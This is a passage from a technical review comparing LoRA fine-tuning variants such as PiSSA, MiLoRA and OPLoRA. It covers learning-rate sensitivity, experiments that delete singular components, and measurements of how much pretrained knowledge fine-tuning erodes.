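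*A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* reports the same pattern for a different model and other starting points. The study covers 20 variants in more than 3,000 experiments, including tests of eight learning rates on Llama 3.1-8B with rank-8 adapters. At the lowest rate, 1e-6, LoRA-GA scored 64.06 percent on GSM8K and plain LoRA scored 52.82 percent. With each method at its best rate, the top variant, LoRA+, scored 75.59 percent and plain LoRA scored 75.51 percent. LoRA-GA's initial gradients were about 100 times larger than LoRA's, which helped when the learning rate was too low but gave no lasting advantage.

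The same experiments also show that a shortage of steps can make one method look better. At a fixed learning rate of 5e-5, LoRA's score fell from 72.71 to 65.28 percent when the batch size rose to 256, while LoRA-GA's stayed about the same. The gaps between methods narrowed when a smaller batch or more data allowed more steps. These runs all used a single random seed, so small differences between methods are unreliable.

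### Curvature and the best learning rate

*Learning Rate Matters* explains the different best rates by how sharply the loss curves at the start of training. The Hessian is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, and its largest eigenvalue, λ, is the curvature in the direction where the loss bends most. Take the simplest case, a loss of ½λx² with a single parameter x. The gradient is λx, so one step of gradient descent with learning rate η gives

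x′ = (1 − ηλ)x

With a learning rate of η = 1/λ, where λ is the curvature of the loss, a single step reaches the minimum. With η above 2/λ, every step moves farther from the minimum. Raising λ from 1 to 10 lowers the best rate from 1 to 0.1 and the limit from 2 to 0.2, so an adapter whose loss has ten times the curvature should need one tenth the learning rate.

The group estimated λ separately for each weight matrix, using 500 training examples and the adapters' starting values. For the query matrices of Qwen3-0.6B, PiSSA's λ was typically about 10 times LoRA's, and MiLoRA's was about twice LoRA's. This fits the size of the adapters' starting factors, since larger factors make the output more sensitive to each entry. In the training runs, PiSSA's best learning rate was 10 times lower than LoRA's, and MiLoRA's was 3.2 times lower.

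Curvature also helps explain why the results differ between models. At a learning rate of 2e-5 and a batch size of 128, MiLoRA outperformed LoRA on Gemma but only matched it on LLaMA 2-7B, where the two methods had nearly the same curvature.

But the relationship between curvature and the best learning rate is only approximate. On Qwen, LoRA-GA had up to 100 times LoRA's curvature, but its best learning rate was only about 18 times lower than LoRA's. On Gemma and LLaMA 2-7B, PiSSA again had much higher curvature than LoRA, but its best learning rate was only 1.8 times lower at a batch size of 16 and 3.2 times lower at 128.

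The formula also fails to predict the learning rates themselves. In layer 20 of the Qwen model, LoRA's λ was 4.7, which would give a rate of about 0.2, but the best rate in practice was 0.0002. One reason is that the formula describes plain gradient descent, whereas these runs used AdamW, which rescales every gradient. Another is that the curvature varies greatly within a model. PiSSA's λ was 53.8 in layer 20 and 2.3 in layer 26, yet both layers used the same learning rate.

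The theory implies that the method with the highest curvature should be the first to become unstable. This happened in some runs but not in others. On LLaMA 2-7B with rank-8 adapters and a batch size of 16, PiSSA's mathematics score fell to 0.84 at a learning rate of 2e-3, while LoRA scored 27.71. With rank-128 adapters and a batch size of 128, PiSSA scored 27.83 at a learning rate of 1.1e-3, while LoRA and MiLoRA both scored zero. *Beware of the Batch Size* points out that measuring curvature at the starting point can't show how it changes during training.

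The measurement is still useful for narrowing a learning-rate search. It takes about ten minutes per layer on one GPU, and it correctly indicated that PiSSA needs a lower rate than LoRA on all three models.

### Differences that depend on rank

Small differences remain after tuning and seem to depend on the adapter's rank. On Gemma's mathematics tests, PiSSA was up to 1.67 points behind LoRA at ranks of 32 and below. The gap was at most 0.11 points at rank 64, and PiSSA was ahead by 0.22 points at rank 128 and 0.33 at rank 256. MiLoRA tended to beat LoRA at low ranks but lost this advantage at higher ones.

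The results for the other models are partly consistent with this. The table gives each method's best average score of all the learning rates and batch sizes tested in *Learning Rate Matters*. The programming scores average HumanEval and MBPP, another set of short programming tasks.

| Model and task | Rank | LoRA | MiLoRA | PiSSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B, mathematics | 8 | 49.05 | 49.40 | 48.51 |
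| | 128 | 49.60 | 49.17 | 49.43 |
| LLaMA 2-7B, mathematics | 8 | 32.94 | 33.55 | 31.91 |
| | 32 | 34.62 | 34.85 | 34.31 |
| | 128 | 35.91 | 36.02 | 35.83 |
| LLaMA 2-7B, programming | 8 | 36.10 | 33.95 | 34.05 |
| | 32 | 37.65 | 36.10 | 35.00 |
| | 128 | 37.55 | 37.42 | 37.35 |

In mathematics, MiLoRA beats PiSSA at rank 8 on both models, by 0.89 and 1.64 points. At rank 128, PiSSA is slightly ahead on Qwen, and the two methods score almost the same on LLaMA. In programming, MiLoRA and PiSSA score almost the same at rank 8, and LoRA beats both at every rank. The programming results are the least certain because the LLaMA scores come from single runs and HumanEval is a small benchmark.

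The trend in mathematics is consistent enough to suggest that starting from the largest few components works slightly worse when the adapter is small, though the study doesn't explain why. Increasing the rank has a much larger effect. For LoRA on LLaMA 2-7B, going from rank 8 to rank 128 added about three points. Getting this benefit requires tuning the learning rate for each rank. On Gemma, LoRA's best rate was 5.6 times higher at rank 4 than at rank 256, so a comparison that uses one rate for every rank can make larger adapters look less useful than they are.

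### Limits of the re-tests

The largest model in these learning-rate and batch-size sweeps has 13 billion parameters. *Learning Rate Matters* tests LLaMA 2-13B only on mathematics, where the best and worst methods differed by up to 1.81 points. The original PiSSA experiments used models with up to 70 billion parameters, and neither 2026 study tested whether tuning would remove PiSSA's lead over LoRA at that size.

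Both studies also kept some settings fixed for every method. *Learning Rate Matters* took its schedule, warm-up and choice of matrices from the PiSSA paper. The Pohang researchers found that warm-up made little difference to LoRA, but that scores fell by about five points when the learning rate was not gradually reduced. A schedule that suited one method better than another could therefore produce a difference as large as those that remain after tuning.

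A different starting point may still do better than these methods, even though they reach similar peak accuracy. *Learning Rate Matters* cites LoRA-One, which starts from the gradient of the new task, as an exception. Its inventors reported a lead of about two points over LoRA on a Llama model, even after tuning the learning rates.

Tuning also takes a lot of compute. *Beware of the Batch Size* used about 1,058 GPU hours to measure one method across nine batch sizes. Someone with only enough compute for a single run may care more about how a method performs at a standard setting than about its best result. In the LLaMA 2-7B runs, a learning rate of 2e-4 with a batch size of 16 would have favoured LoRA and MiLoRA by about three points, and 2e-5 would have favoured PiSSA by more than four.

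The two 2026 studies compare PiSSA and MiLoRA only by accuracy on the tasks they were trained for. One of MiLoRA's main aims was to preserve the model's earlier knowledge, and two adapters with the same mathematics score could differ greatly in how much of it they keep.

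## Which singular components a pretrained model depends on

PiSSA and MiLoRA are both based on the premise that large singular components hold knowledge and small ones hold mostly noise. Deletion experiments test this premise. Wang and colleagues cite one of the earliest, LASER, in support of MiLoRA.

### Deleting small components from one matrix

Sharma, Ash and Misra (2023), in *The Truth is in There*, introduced LASER (layer-selective rank reduction), which keeps only the largest singular components of a single weight matrix in a trained model. For each task, they searched over the two feed-forward matrices in every layer and seven shares of components to keep, from 90 percent down to 1 percent. GPT-J, an open model with six billion parameters, has 28 layers, so there were 392 possible deletions. They chose the best one using a fifth of the questions and tested it on the rest.

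The best-known result is for GPT-J on CounterFact, a set of questions about facts such as a person's mother tongue. The best deletion left about 40 of the 4,096 components in the input matrix of the last layer's feed-forward network, and raised accuracy from 13.1 to 24.0 percent. The table gives some of the other results. Those deletions were also in feed-forward input matrices, except the one for epistemic reasoning, which was in an output matrix.

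| Task | Model | Layer | Components kept | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CounterFact | GPT-J | 28 of 28 | 1% | 13.1 | 24.0 |
| CounterFact | LLaMA 2-7B | 29 of 32 | 5% | 35.6 | 37.6 |
| HotPotQA (questions with long answers) | GPT-J | 28 of 28 | 10% | 19.6 | 19.5 |
| FEVER (true or false claims) | LLaMA 2-7B | 31 of 32 | 20% | 59.3 | 64.5 |
| Gender from a short biography | GPT-J | 15 of 28 | 1% | 70.9 | 97.5 |
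| Epistemic reasoning | LLaMA 2-7B | 29 of 32 | 1% | 44.8 | 63.4 |

The gains vary a lot. LLaMA 2-7B improved by only two points on CounterFact, and on HotPotQA even the best deletion didn't help GPT-J. Some large gains are also less impressive than they look. On the biographies, GPT-J's accuracy rose by almost 27 points, but its average loss on the correct answers got worse, from 3.86 to 4.20. This task has only two possible answers, so a shift in their relative probabilities can change accuracy considerably.

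Deleting components helped only in some matrices and layers. On CounterFact, deleting them from the feed-forward matrices in GPT-J's early layers made the model worse, and deletion began to help only around layer 20. Large deletions from the attention matrices did little harm but also helped little. Even helpful deletions made GPT-J worse at predicting text from the Pile, the collection it was trained on. Deleting components from the feed-forward input matrices raised its perplexity there, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, from 4.8 to 5.0.

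Sharma and colleagues also counted how often each CounterFact fact appeared in the Pile, by looking for passages that mention both the subject and the answer. The largest gains were on facts that appeared rarely. On the questions that deletion corrected, the intact model had mostly answered with common words such as "the" or "of". When they kept only the small components, the model gave either common words or a wrong answer of the right type, such as another language. They suggest that the large and small components produce conflicting answers, which leads the model to output a common word.

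GPT-J recovered rare facts after losing the smallest 99 percent of the components in one matrix, so it must have stored those facts in the remaining 1 percent or in other matrices. This supports describing small components as noisy, at least in late feed-forward layers, and fits poorly with the idea that they hold long-tail knowledge.

LASER also provides little evidence about the smallest components, which MiLoRA trains, because keeping only 1 percent of a matrix also deletes nearly everything that MiLoRA freezes as valuable. Two further results suggest that the benefit doesn't depend specifically on singular components. Setting the smallest individual weights to zero gave a similar improvement on CounterFact. Removing the layer completely could also outperform the intact model, although keeping the top components worked better. Part of the gain may therefore come from weakening a layer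 that was harmful for this task.

Deleting small components throughout a model is much more damaging. *SLORR* (2026) reports that truncating the matrices in all the blocks of a Llama model with 135 million parameters raised perplexity from 20 to 30 when the blocks kept 90 percent of their parameters, and to about 6,200 when they kept half. More components were probably deleted than these percentages suggest, because a square matrix stored as two thin factors needs 90 percent of its original space to hold 45 percent of its components.

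How much a model relies on its small components also depends partly on how it was trained. When training included a penalty that favours low-rank matrices, the uncut model's perplexity was 20.8, almost as good as without the penalty, but it rose only to 101 when the blocks kept half their parameters.

### Random matrices as a baseline

A small component could be a leftover from the random numbers that a matrix contained before training, or training could have shaped it. Staats, Thamm and Rosenow (2024), in *Small Singular Values Matter*, used random matrix theory to distinguish the two. If the entries of a large m×n matrix are independent random numbers with mean zero and standard deviation s, and n is the larger dimension, nearly all its singular values lie between

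s(√n − √m) and s(√n + √m)

The Marchenko–Pastur law gives this range and the distribution of values within it. For a 1,024 by 4,096 matrix with s = 0.02, the range is 0.64 to 1.92. Singular values outside this range are evidence that training changed the matrix in a structured way.

For a square matrix, the lower limit is zero, and no singular value can fall below that, so this test can't find unusually small values. All the attention matrices in LLaMA 2-7B are square, including the query matrix that Wang and colleagues measured.

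Staats and colleagues examined BERT, Pythia-410M and Llama 3.1-8B. The query, key and value matrices had unusually large singular values, while those in the attention output matrices stayed close to the random baseline. Pythia also had unusually small singular values in both feed-forward matrices. Llama had them in two of its three feed-forward matrices and in its key and value matrices, which aren't square.

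The group then compared the input directions of each matrix with the directions in which its inputs vary most. In one of BERT's feed-forward matrices, the match exceeded 0.5 for the largest and smallest components but was much lower for those in the middle, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match and chance would give roughly 0.1. In Pythia, the match for the largest components appeared within the first 1,000 training steps, but in one feed-forward matrix the match for the smallest components appeared only late in training.

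This shows that training shaped some of the smallest components, but not that a large part of the input passes through them, because the measure takes the best match with any direction of variation, however weak.

Deleting components gives more direct evidence of which ones a model depends on. Staats and colleagues divided the components of Pythia's matrices into ten equal groups by size, and deleted one group at a time from every matrix of a given type. Deleting the largest tenth raised perplexity most. In the query, key and value matrices, perplexity rose less with each smaller group. In the feed-forward matrices, however, deleting the smallest tenth raised perplexity more than deleting a tenth from the middle, even though the model had not been fine-tuned.

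### Deletion before and after fine-tuning

The same study tested BERT on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions. Deleting the smallest tenth of the components from every matrix except the embeddings before fine-tuning kept the final accuracy within the normal variation between runs, but deleting them after fine-tuning reduced accuracy sharply. Deleting the largest tenth, whether before or after fine-tuning, reduced accuracy to near guessing. The conference version of *Small Singular Values Matter* adds that the smallest tenth can be the third most influential of the ten groups after fine-tuning.

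Staats and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning works mainly through the small components. They use this to reconcile LASER's results, which came from deleting components without fine-tuning, with earlier results in which models were fine-tuned first and small components were essential. On this view, small components would be the natural place for new learning, which is the assumption behind MiLoRA.

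But fine-tuning can repair the damage from removing components only if they are removed before it starts. The first result could therefore occur even if the pretrained model depended on those components, and the second could occur even if fine-tuning put no new information in them. A fairer test would delete the same components after fine-tuning and then train for a little longer.

*RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT* (2025) found that fine-tuning changed the singular values by at most 0.005, with no larger shifts among the largest or smallest values, and that restoring the original values hardly affected performance. But singular values measure only the sizes of the components. Fine-tuning can rotate the directions u and v while leaving every singular value almost unchanged, so the small components could still have changed in a way that mattered.

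### Deletion in newer models

In *Spectral Tail Interventions in Decoder-Only Language Models*, Shihab, Akhter and colleagues (2026) deleted the largest 1 percent of components from selected layers of four models with up to 14 billion parameters. In Llama 3.1-8B, they edited nine of the 32 layers, chosen from the weights alone. Deleting the top components of the query and key matrices removed two of the 128 directions in each attention head, but accuracy on GSM8K fell from 57.8 to 32.7 percent. Deleting the bottom half left accuracy at about 58 percent.

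Large components make up much of a matrix, so deleting them also changes the matrix more. To separate the effect of size from that of direction, Shihab and colleagues made edits with matching singular values but random directions. Across four models and five reasoning tests, deleting the real top components did more damage than the random edits in all 20 comparisons, and the difference was statistically significant in 18. On GSM8K, the random edit lowered Llama's score by only 2.6 points. The damage therefore depends on the learned directions of the large components as well as their size.

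Shihab and colleagues also found that after the deletion, attention to the words relevant to a problem fell by 18 percentage points, and errors in which the model attached a value to the wrong person or variable rose by 21 points. General text prediction barely got worse (perplexity on Wikipedia text rose by only 0.10), so measuring perplexity alone would have missed most of the damage.

Dewage, Pensky and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Outliers Reveal Dominant Learned Structure in Transformer Attention*, divided the components of attention matrices into those above the Marchenko–Pastur limit and those below it. They then deleted one group or the other and tested the models on HellaSwag (choosing the most sensible continuation of a passage), PIQA (everyday physical reasoning) and MMLU (exam questions on many subjects). Scores are percentages of correct answers.

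| Model | Deleted components | HellaSwag | PIQA | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | None | 81.4 | 82.3 | 62.7 |
| | All above the limit | 25.6 | 50.8 | 26.9 |
| LLaMA 2-7B | None | 76.0 | 79.0 | 45.8 |
| | An equal number below the limit | 71.0 | 75.2 | 32.9 |
| LLaMA 3-8B | None | 82.1 | 81.2 | 66.0 |
| | Some below the limit, value matrices only | 64.9 | 77.9 | 25.4 |
| Random guessing | | 25 | 50 | 25 |

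Without its large components, Mistral-7B did little better than guessing. But these made up about a third of the components in its attention matrices, far more than PiSSA would train. Dewage and colleagues report no results for deleting Mistral's components below the limit, so the table doesn't compare the two kinds of deletion in the same model.

The results for LLaMA 2-7B are evidence against a simple division between knowledge in the components above the limit and noise in those below it. Deleting components below the limit lowered the score by five points on HellaSwag but by almost 13 on MMLU, which was more than half of the model's lead over guessing. MMLU depends more on factual knowledge, and Dewage and colleagues suggest that such knowledge is spread more widely across the components. They chose the deleted components at random from those below the limit, so the very smallest may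 still be unimportant.

In a more extreme case, deleting about a fifth of the components of LLaMA 3-8B's value matrices, all of them below the limit, reduced MMLU accuracy to the level of guessing. The components below the limit are therefore not random, and together they account for 57 percent of the sum of the squared singular values in these matrices.

### Why a singular value can mislead

A component's output for an input x has size σ·|v·x|, which depends as much on the input as on the singular value. For the matrix diag(10, 3, 0.1), an input of size 100 along the third direction produces an output of size 10, as does an input of size 1 along the first.

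Averaged over many inputs, the squared output error from deleting component i is

σᵢ² · average of (vᵢ·x)²

The errors from deleting several components add up because the components' output directions are perpendicular. *Different Prompts, Different Ranks* (2026) points out that the largest components best approximate W, but model compression needs the best approximation of WX, where the columns of X are real inputs.

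*SVD-LLM* (2024) corrects for this by rescaling the matrix before decomposing it. It finds a matrix S for which SSᵀ = XXᵀ, and decomposes WS instead of W. Each singular value of WS equals the output error from deleting that component. Suppose the inputs to diag(10, 3, 0.1) are uncorrelated, with total sizes of 1, 1 and 100 along the three directions. S is then diag(1, 1, 100), and WS is diag(10, 3, 10). The third component, which had the smallest singular value, is now tied for the largest. Deleting the second component now causes the smallest error, 3.

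*ASVD* (2023) describes a simpler correction that scales each input entry by its average absolute value. Some fine-tuning methods also use inputs to choose directions, either to protect existing knowledge or to learn a task. PiSSA and MiLoRA choose directions from W alone, so neither can distinguish a small component that receives strong inputs from one that receives almost none.

Even the error in a layer's output may not predict the effect on the model, because later layers may dampen a large change or amplify a small one. *Zero Sum SVD* (2026) therefore ranks components by their estimated effect on the loss. If G is the gradient of the loss with respect to W, deleting component i changes the loss by approximately −σᵢ·uᵢᵀGvᵢ. This estimate is reliable only for small changes, so it works better for small components than for the largest ones.

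*The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction* (Xu, 2026) gives an example in which two changes of the same size have different effects. The unembedding, the last matrix in a language model, gives every word in the vocabulary a score. After "She poured the milk into the", both "cup" and "glass" are plausible, so raising the score of one by ε and lowering the other by ε could reverse the model's choice. Making the same change to the scores of two implausible words has almost no effect.

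Xu altered the final state of ten models from the Pythia, Llama and Qwen families along the 5 percent of directions with the smallest singular values, and compared this with changes of equal length along random directions. In all ten models, changes along the directions with small singular values moved the scores less but affected the prediction several times as much on average. The vocabulary as a whole varies little along these directions, but likely words differ strongly.

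Deleting the smallest components of the unembedding raised the loss more than deleting the same number of random directions, whether Xu removed 5, 10 or 20 percent. A tenth of the documents accounted for most of the excess loss. The largest directions also matter, because they change the scores so much. Xu studied only the unembedding, where no later layer can compensate for a change, so the result may not hold for the attention and feed-forward matrices.

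### Needed components and trainable components

Deletion sets a singular value to zero, whereas training can adjust a component slightly or change its direction. If a model depends on a component for mathematics, a small adjustment to it might improve the model's mathematics more than a change anywhere else, but it might also disturb other abilities that use the same component. Both effects are possible for the top query and key components in Llama 3.1-8B, because deleting them hurt GSM8K and also lowered accuracy on working out what pronouns and names refer to in long texts, from 73.6 to 61.8 percent.

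Shihab and colleagues warn that the directions a model most depends on aren't necessarily the best ones to train. They also tested training those directions with a variant of PiSSA that gives even more weight to the largest components while keeping the overall size of the starting product the same. With a shared learning rate, the variant reached a target score on GSM8K in 540 steps, compared with 680 for PiSSA and 920 for LoRA. The gain was again in speed, since its final scores were not clearly better than PiSSA's.

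It is also unclear whether the model depends on what pretraining stored in the small components. In the BERT experiment, full fine-tuning could refill the directions that deletion had emptied, so the model may have needed them only for new learning.

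## Which starting point forgets less

Wang and colleagues designed MiLoRA to preserve what a model already knows. Testing whether it does requires comparing fine-tuned models, because deletion experiments don't involve training with MiLoRA.

### Measuring forgetting

A simple measure of forgetting is the accuracy a model loses on tasks outside its fine-tuning data, but gains on some questions can hide losses on others. *Scaling Laws for Forgetting When Fine-Tuning Large Language Models* (Kalajdzievski, 2024) showed this with the chat version of LLaMA 2-7B. After 200 steps of training on OpenOrca, a collection of instructions with model-written answers, the model's accuracy on hard science questions fell only from 54.1 to 52.0 percent, but it gave the same answer as before on only 67.2 percent of them.

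Kalajdzievski therefore proposed comparing the fine-tuned model's predictions on general text with those of the original model, and not with the correct answers. In the version that Wang and colleagues use, p is the list of probabilities the original model gives to each possible next token, and q is the fine-tuned model's list. The forgetting score is the cross-entropy

−Σ p·log q

averaged over the text. This score is above zero even for an unchanged model, because the original model is never completely certain. Suppose it gives two words a probability of 50 percent each. An unchanged model then scores 0.69, and a model that now gives them 90 and 10 percent scores 1.20. Only the difference, 0.51, is due to fine-tuning.

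Fine-tuning can also make a model forget some of its safety training. In Kalajdzievski's test, the original chat model refused 32 of 50 harmful requests. With a rank-8 LoRA adapter, it refused 24 after fine-tuning on news articles and 16 after fine-tuning on OpenOrca data.

### MiLoRA's result and the effect of step size

Wang and colleagues measured forgetting in the LLaMA 2-7B models from their long mathematics run, using text from WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles.

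| | LoRA | PiSSA | MiLoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forgetting score (lower is better) | 3.24 | 6.07 | 2.54 |
| Average mathematics score | 38.7 | 37.0 | 40.7 |

MiLoRA caused the least forgetting and PiSSA the most, as Wang and colleagues had predicted. They don't report the model's score before fine-tuning, so the differences between these numbers are more meaningful than their ratios.

All three methods used a learning rate of 3e-4. Later learning-rate sweeps showed that this was too high for PiSSA, which has larger starting factors. Steps that are too large can move a model far from its pretrained weights without teaching it more of the task, which would explain why PiSSA learned least and forgot most. The smaller gap between LoRA and MiLoRA is also hard to attribute to the starting point, because LoRA's adapter had twice the scaling factor.

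Step size may not fully explain the difference in forgetting. In the two weight matrices that Wang and colleagues examined, the main part of the update was larger for LoRA than for PiSSA, yet LoRA forgot far less. This could be because PiSSA's update overlapped much more with the strong directions of W. But the measured sizes cover only 64 directions of each update, while PiSSA's can have up to 128, and the two matrices may not be typical of the whole model.

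### Comparisons at equal accuracy

Models that learn more usually forget more, so a fair test must account for how much each model learned. Kalajdzievski trained LoRA adapters of ranks 8 to 256 and found that a linear function of the fine-tuning loss predicted forgetting well. Each 0.1 reduction in that loss raised the forgetting score by about 0.17 on OpenOrca and 0.11 on the news articles, largely regardless of rank. A method that learns less will therefore tend to forget less, whichever components it starts from. Researchers should compare methods at the same task accuracy, or over the full curve of learning against forgetting.

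Quercia, Bangun and colleagues (2026) come close to such a test in *Least but not Last*. They fine-tuned LLaMA 2-7B with PiSSA's original settings, with MiLoRA's, and with PiSSA's settings at a higher learning rate. Each cell below gives accuracy, then the forgetting score, both averaged over four runs.

| Start | Settings | Mathematics | Programming | Commonsense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PiSSA | PiSSA's | 39.5 / 3.26 | 34.3 / 3.19 | 84.2 / 3.24 |
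| PiSSA | PiSSA's, higher rate | 21.3 / 7.23 | 37.9 / 4.71 | 82.4 / 3.64 |
| MiLoRA | PiSSA's, higher rate | 32.0 / 5.00 | 29.7 / 5.25 | 84.3 / 3.21 |
| MiLoRA | MiLoRA's | 40.2 / 4.27 | 39.4 / 3.59 | 74.6 / 10.68 |

The best-matched pair is in the commonsense results, where PiSSA at its original learning rate and MiLoRA at the higher rate reached almost the same accuracy with the same rank, batch size and number of epochs. Their forgetting scores differed by 0.03, which is within the variation between runs. PiSSA's large disadvantage disappeared when each method had a suitable learning rate.

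The other two tasks gave opposite results. In mathematics, PiSSA forgot less than MiLoRA, with nearly equal accuracy, when each used its inventors' settings. In programming, MiLoRA with its inventors' settings learned more and forgot less than PiSSA at the higher learning rate. These pairs also differ in rank and batch size, so they don't isolate the effect of the starting point. Some runs at the higher learning rate failed because their gradients exploded, which explains the poor averages for both methods in mathematics and for MiLoRA in programming.

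The settings could affect forgetting far more than the choice of components. On the commonsense task, MiLoRA's forgetting score was 3.21 with one set of settings and 10.68 with another. That gap is about twice as large as the gap between PiSSA and MiLoRA in the original WikiText test.

MiLoRA's advantage is clearer in the image experiments by Quercia and colleagues. They took a vision model trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and fine-tuned it on other image sets. On CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, PiSSA and MiLoRA both reached about 93 percent accuracy, but accuracy on ImageNet fell by 8.2 points with PiSSA and 3.4 with MiLoRA. With a larger vision model, the average drop was 9.2 points for PiSSA and 7.6 for MiLoRA, again with similar accuracy on the new tasks.

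Equal accuracy doesn't rule out step size as a cause of the difference in forgetting. The methods shared a learning rate and trained for up to 200 epochs, by which time accuracy on the new task had levelled off. PiSSA's larger steps could have kept changing the weights after that point, causing more forgetting with little gain in accuracy. Recording accuracy and forgetting throughout training, at several learning rates for each method, would separate the effect of step size from that of the starting components.

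### LoRA compared with full fine-tuning

Even with a random start, LoRA usually forgets less than full fine-tuning. *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (2024) compares the two on LLaMA 2-7B, both after continued pretraining on large amounts of text and after training on example instructions. The scores below are average accuracies, from 0 to 1, on three commonsense and science tests, so a higher score means less forgetting.

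| Training | LoRA | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Programming, continued pretraining | 0.617 | 0.545 |
| Programming, instructions | 0.509 | 0.414 |
| Mathematics, continued pretraining | 0.616 | 0.613 |
| Mathematics, instructions | 0.567 | 0.559 |

The LoRA adapters had rank 256, except in the second row, where they had rank 64. LoRA's advantage is large in programming and almost absent in mathematics. The mathematics text used for continued pretraining consisted mainly of English sentences and caused the least forgetting of all the data sets. Lower ranks led to less forgetting, and longer training generally made forgetting worse.

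LoRA also learned less in that study, which could by itself explain why it forgot less. Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024) tested this in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* by training RoBERTa-base to nearly equal accuracy with both methods on six classification tasks. LoRA still forgot less, measured by the model's loss on a sample of its pretraining text, so its advantage doesn't come only from learning less. *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* cites related work in which LoRA changed a model's word predictions less than full fine-tuning did, and the changes were concentrated in places such as the beginnings of sentences.

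The advantage depends on the learning rate, however. Shuttleworth and colleagues trained a rank-8 adapter at several rates. The runs reached similar accuracy on the new task, but higher rates caused more forgetting, and at the highest rates LoRA forgot more than full fine-tuning. This directly supports the concern about PiSSA in the WikiText test, because larger steps can increase forgetting even when the starting point is the same and the final accuracy is similar.

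### Intruder dimensions

Shuttleworth and colleagues traced much of LoRA's forgetting to "intruder dimensions", singular vectors of the fine-tuned matrix that resemble none of the pretrained matrix's singular vectors. To find them, they compared the output directions of each fine-tuned matrix's ten largest components with every output direction of the pretrained matrix. They counted a vector as an intruder if its cosine similarity to every pretrained direction was below a chosen threshold.

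A direction can be new even though the pretrained directions already span the whole space, because it can be an even mixture of many of them. In a space with 4,096 dimensions, a vector in such a direction can have a cosine similarity of only 1/64 with each of 4,096 perpendicular directions. If training adds a large enough component along this vector, the vector becomes one of the main singular vectors of the new matrix.

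Full fine-tuning almost never produced intruders among the ten largest components. LoRA produced them in LLaMA 2-7B at ranks up to at least 256, but a mathematics model with a rank-2048 adapter had none. In RoBERTa-base, the number of intruders had a rank correlation of 0.97 with forgetting but no significant correlation with accuracy on the new task.

To test whether intruders cause forgetting, the group shrank the largest one in each matrix after training. If this component is σuvᵀ, multiplying it by λ gives

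W′ = W + ΔW + (λ − 1)·σuvᵀ

Setting λ = 1 leaves the component unchanged, and λ = 0 removes it. In a LLaMA 2-7B model trained on MetaMathQA with a rank-256 adapter, λ = 0.3 removed a third of the forgetting and lowered task accuracy by only 0.1 percent. Shrinking a pretrained component of similar size made forgetting worse, so the benefit didn't come simply from making the matrix smaller.

The intruders also contained some of what the model had learned. With a rank-16 adapter, the same change removed 46.5 percent of the forgetting but also 15 percent of the task accuracy. A milder reduction, with λ = 0.9, removed 10.5 percent of the forgetting without lowering accuracy.

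Intruder dimensions don't require a random start. Shuttleworth and colleagues found them with PiSSA and three other variants of LoRA, and changing LoRA's random seed didn't change the pattern. They didn't test MiLoRA, but its adapter can also develop large new directions. In the query matrix that Wang and colleagues measured, the 64 main components of MiLoRA's update had a root-mean-square size of about 5.6, compared with 5.5 for the 64 largest components of the pretrained matrix.

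LoRA's intruder dimensions seem to come partly from training both of its factors. When Shuttleworth and colleagues froze A with all its singular values equal to one and trained only B, far fewer large intruder dimensions appeared. They suggest that multiplying two trained matrices exaggerates the differences between large and small singular values.

Intruders can accumulate when a model learns several tasks one after another. The group trained RoBERTa-base on six tasks, merging each LoRA adapter into the weights before starting the next task. Each task added new intruders, and performance on earlier tasks declined faster than with full fine-tuning, especially at low ranks. LoRA usually forgets less than full fine-tuning, but that advantage may not last when adapters are merged repeatedly.

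### Protecting the largest components of the weights

MiLoRA chooses where training starts but leaves the adapter free to move. Quercia and colleagues found that it can alter even the largest singular component, although it begins with the smallest ones. Xiong and Xie (2025), in *OPLoRA*, instead keep the update away from the top k components throughout training. If the columns of U_k and V_k are the top k output and input directions, their update is

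ΔW = P_L·BA·P_R,  P_L = I − U_kU_kᵀ,  P_R = I − V_kV_kᵀ

P_R removes the protected directions from the input before it reaches the adapter, and P_L removes them from the adapter's output. For any protected input direction vᵢ, P_R·vᵢ is zero, so the new matrix still maps vᵢ to σᵢuᵢ. The same argument applies to the transposed matrix. The top k singular values and vectors therefore remain unchanged, whatever values A and B take.

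OPLoRA needs both projections. With W = diag(10, 3, 0.1) and k = 1, P_L alone protects the first row of W but lets training change entries (2,1) and (3,1), so the first input could start to affect the other outputs. With both projections, only the four entries in the lower right corner can change. PiSSA and MiLoRA can both change entry (1,3) in their first step, but OPLoRA never can.

OPLoRA preserves the protected components but doesn't limit how much the others can grow. For example, it could raise entry (3,3) from 0.1 to 25. The component of size 10 would be unchanged but no longer the largest, and any input with a large third entry would produce a very different output. In a large matrix, new mixtures of the unprotected directions could grow in the same way, so OPLoRA doesn't rule out intruder dimensions.

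Xiong and Xie compared OPLoRA with four other methods under the same settings. The next table shows results after one epoch of training on 100,000 examples from MetaMathQA. "Learned" is the average score on GSM8K and MATH, and "retained" is the average score on three tests of science and social reasoning.

| Method | LLaMA 2-7B: learned | LLaMA 2-7B: retained | Qwen2.5-7B: learned | Qwen2.5-7B: retained |
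|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | 25.2 | 49.6 | 64.1 | 61.0 |
| PiSSA | 27.3 | 46.8 | 53.6 | 51.8 |
| MiLoRA | 25.6 | 51.1 | 63.3 | 60.3 |
| LoRA-Null | 27.2 | 50.9 | 59.4 | 56.5 |
| OPLoRA, k = 16 | 28.4 | 51.2 | 65.5 | 61.3 |
| OPLoRA, k = 128 | 28.1 | 51.7 | 65.2 | 61.8 |

OPLoRA learned and retained more than LoRA on both models, which is better evidence than lower forgetting alone. Its lead in retention is only about two points on LLaMA and less than one on Qwen. MiLoRA retained more than LoRA on LLaMA but slightly less on Qwen, even though LoRA didn't have a doubled scaling factor in these runs.

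PiSSA's results again suggest a problem with the learning rate of 3e-4. On Qwen, PiSSA learned about ten points less than LoRA and retained about nine points less. On LLaMA, though, it learned slightly more than LoRA and MiLoRA but retained less than either.

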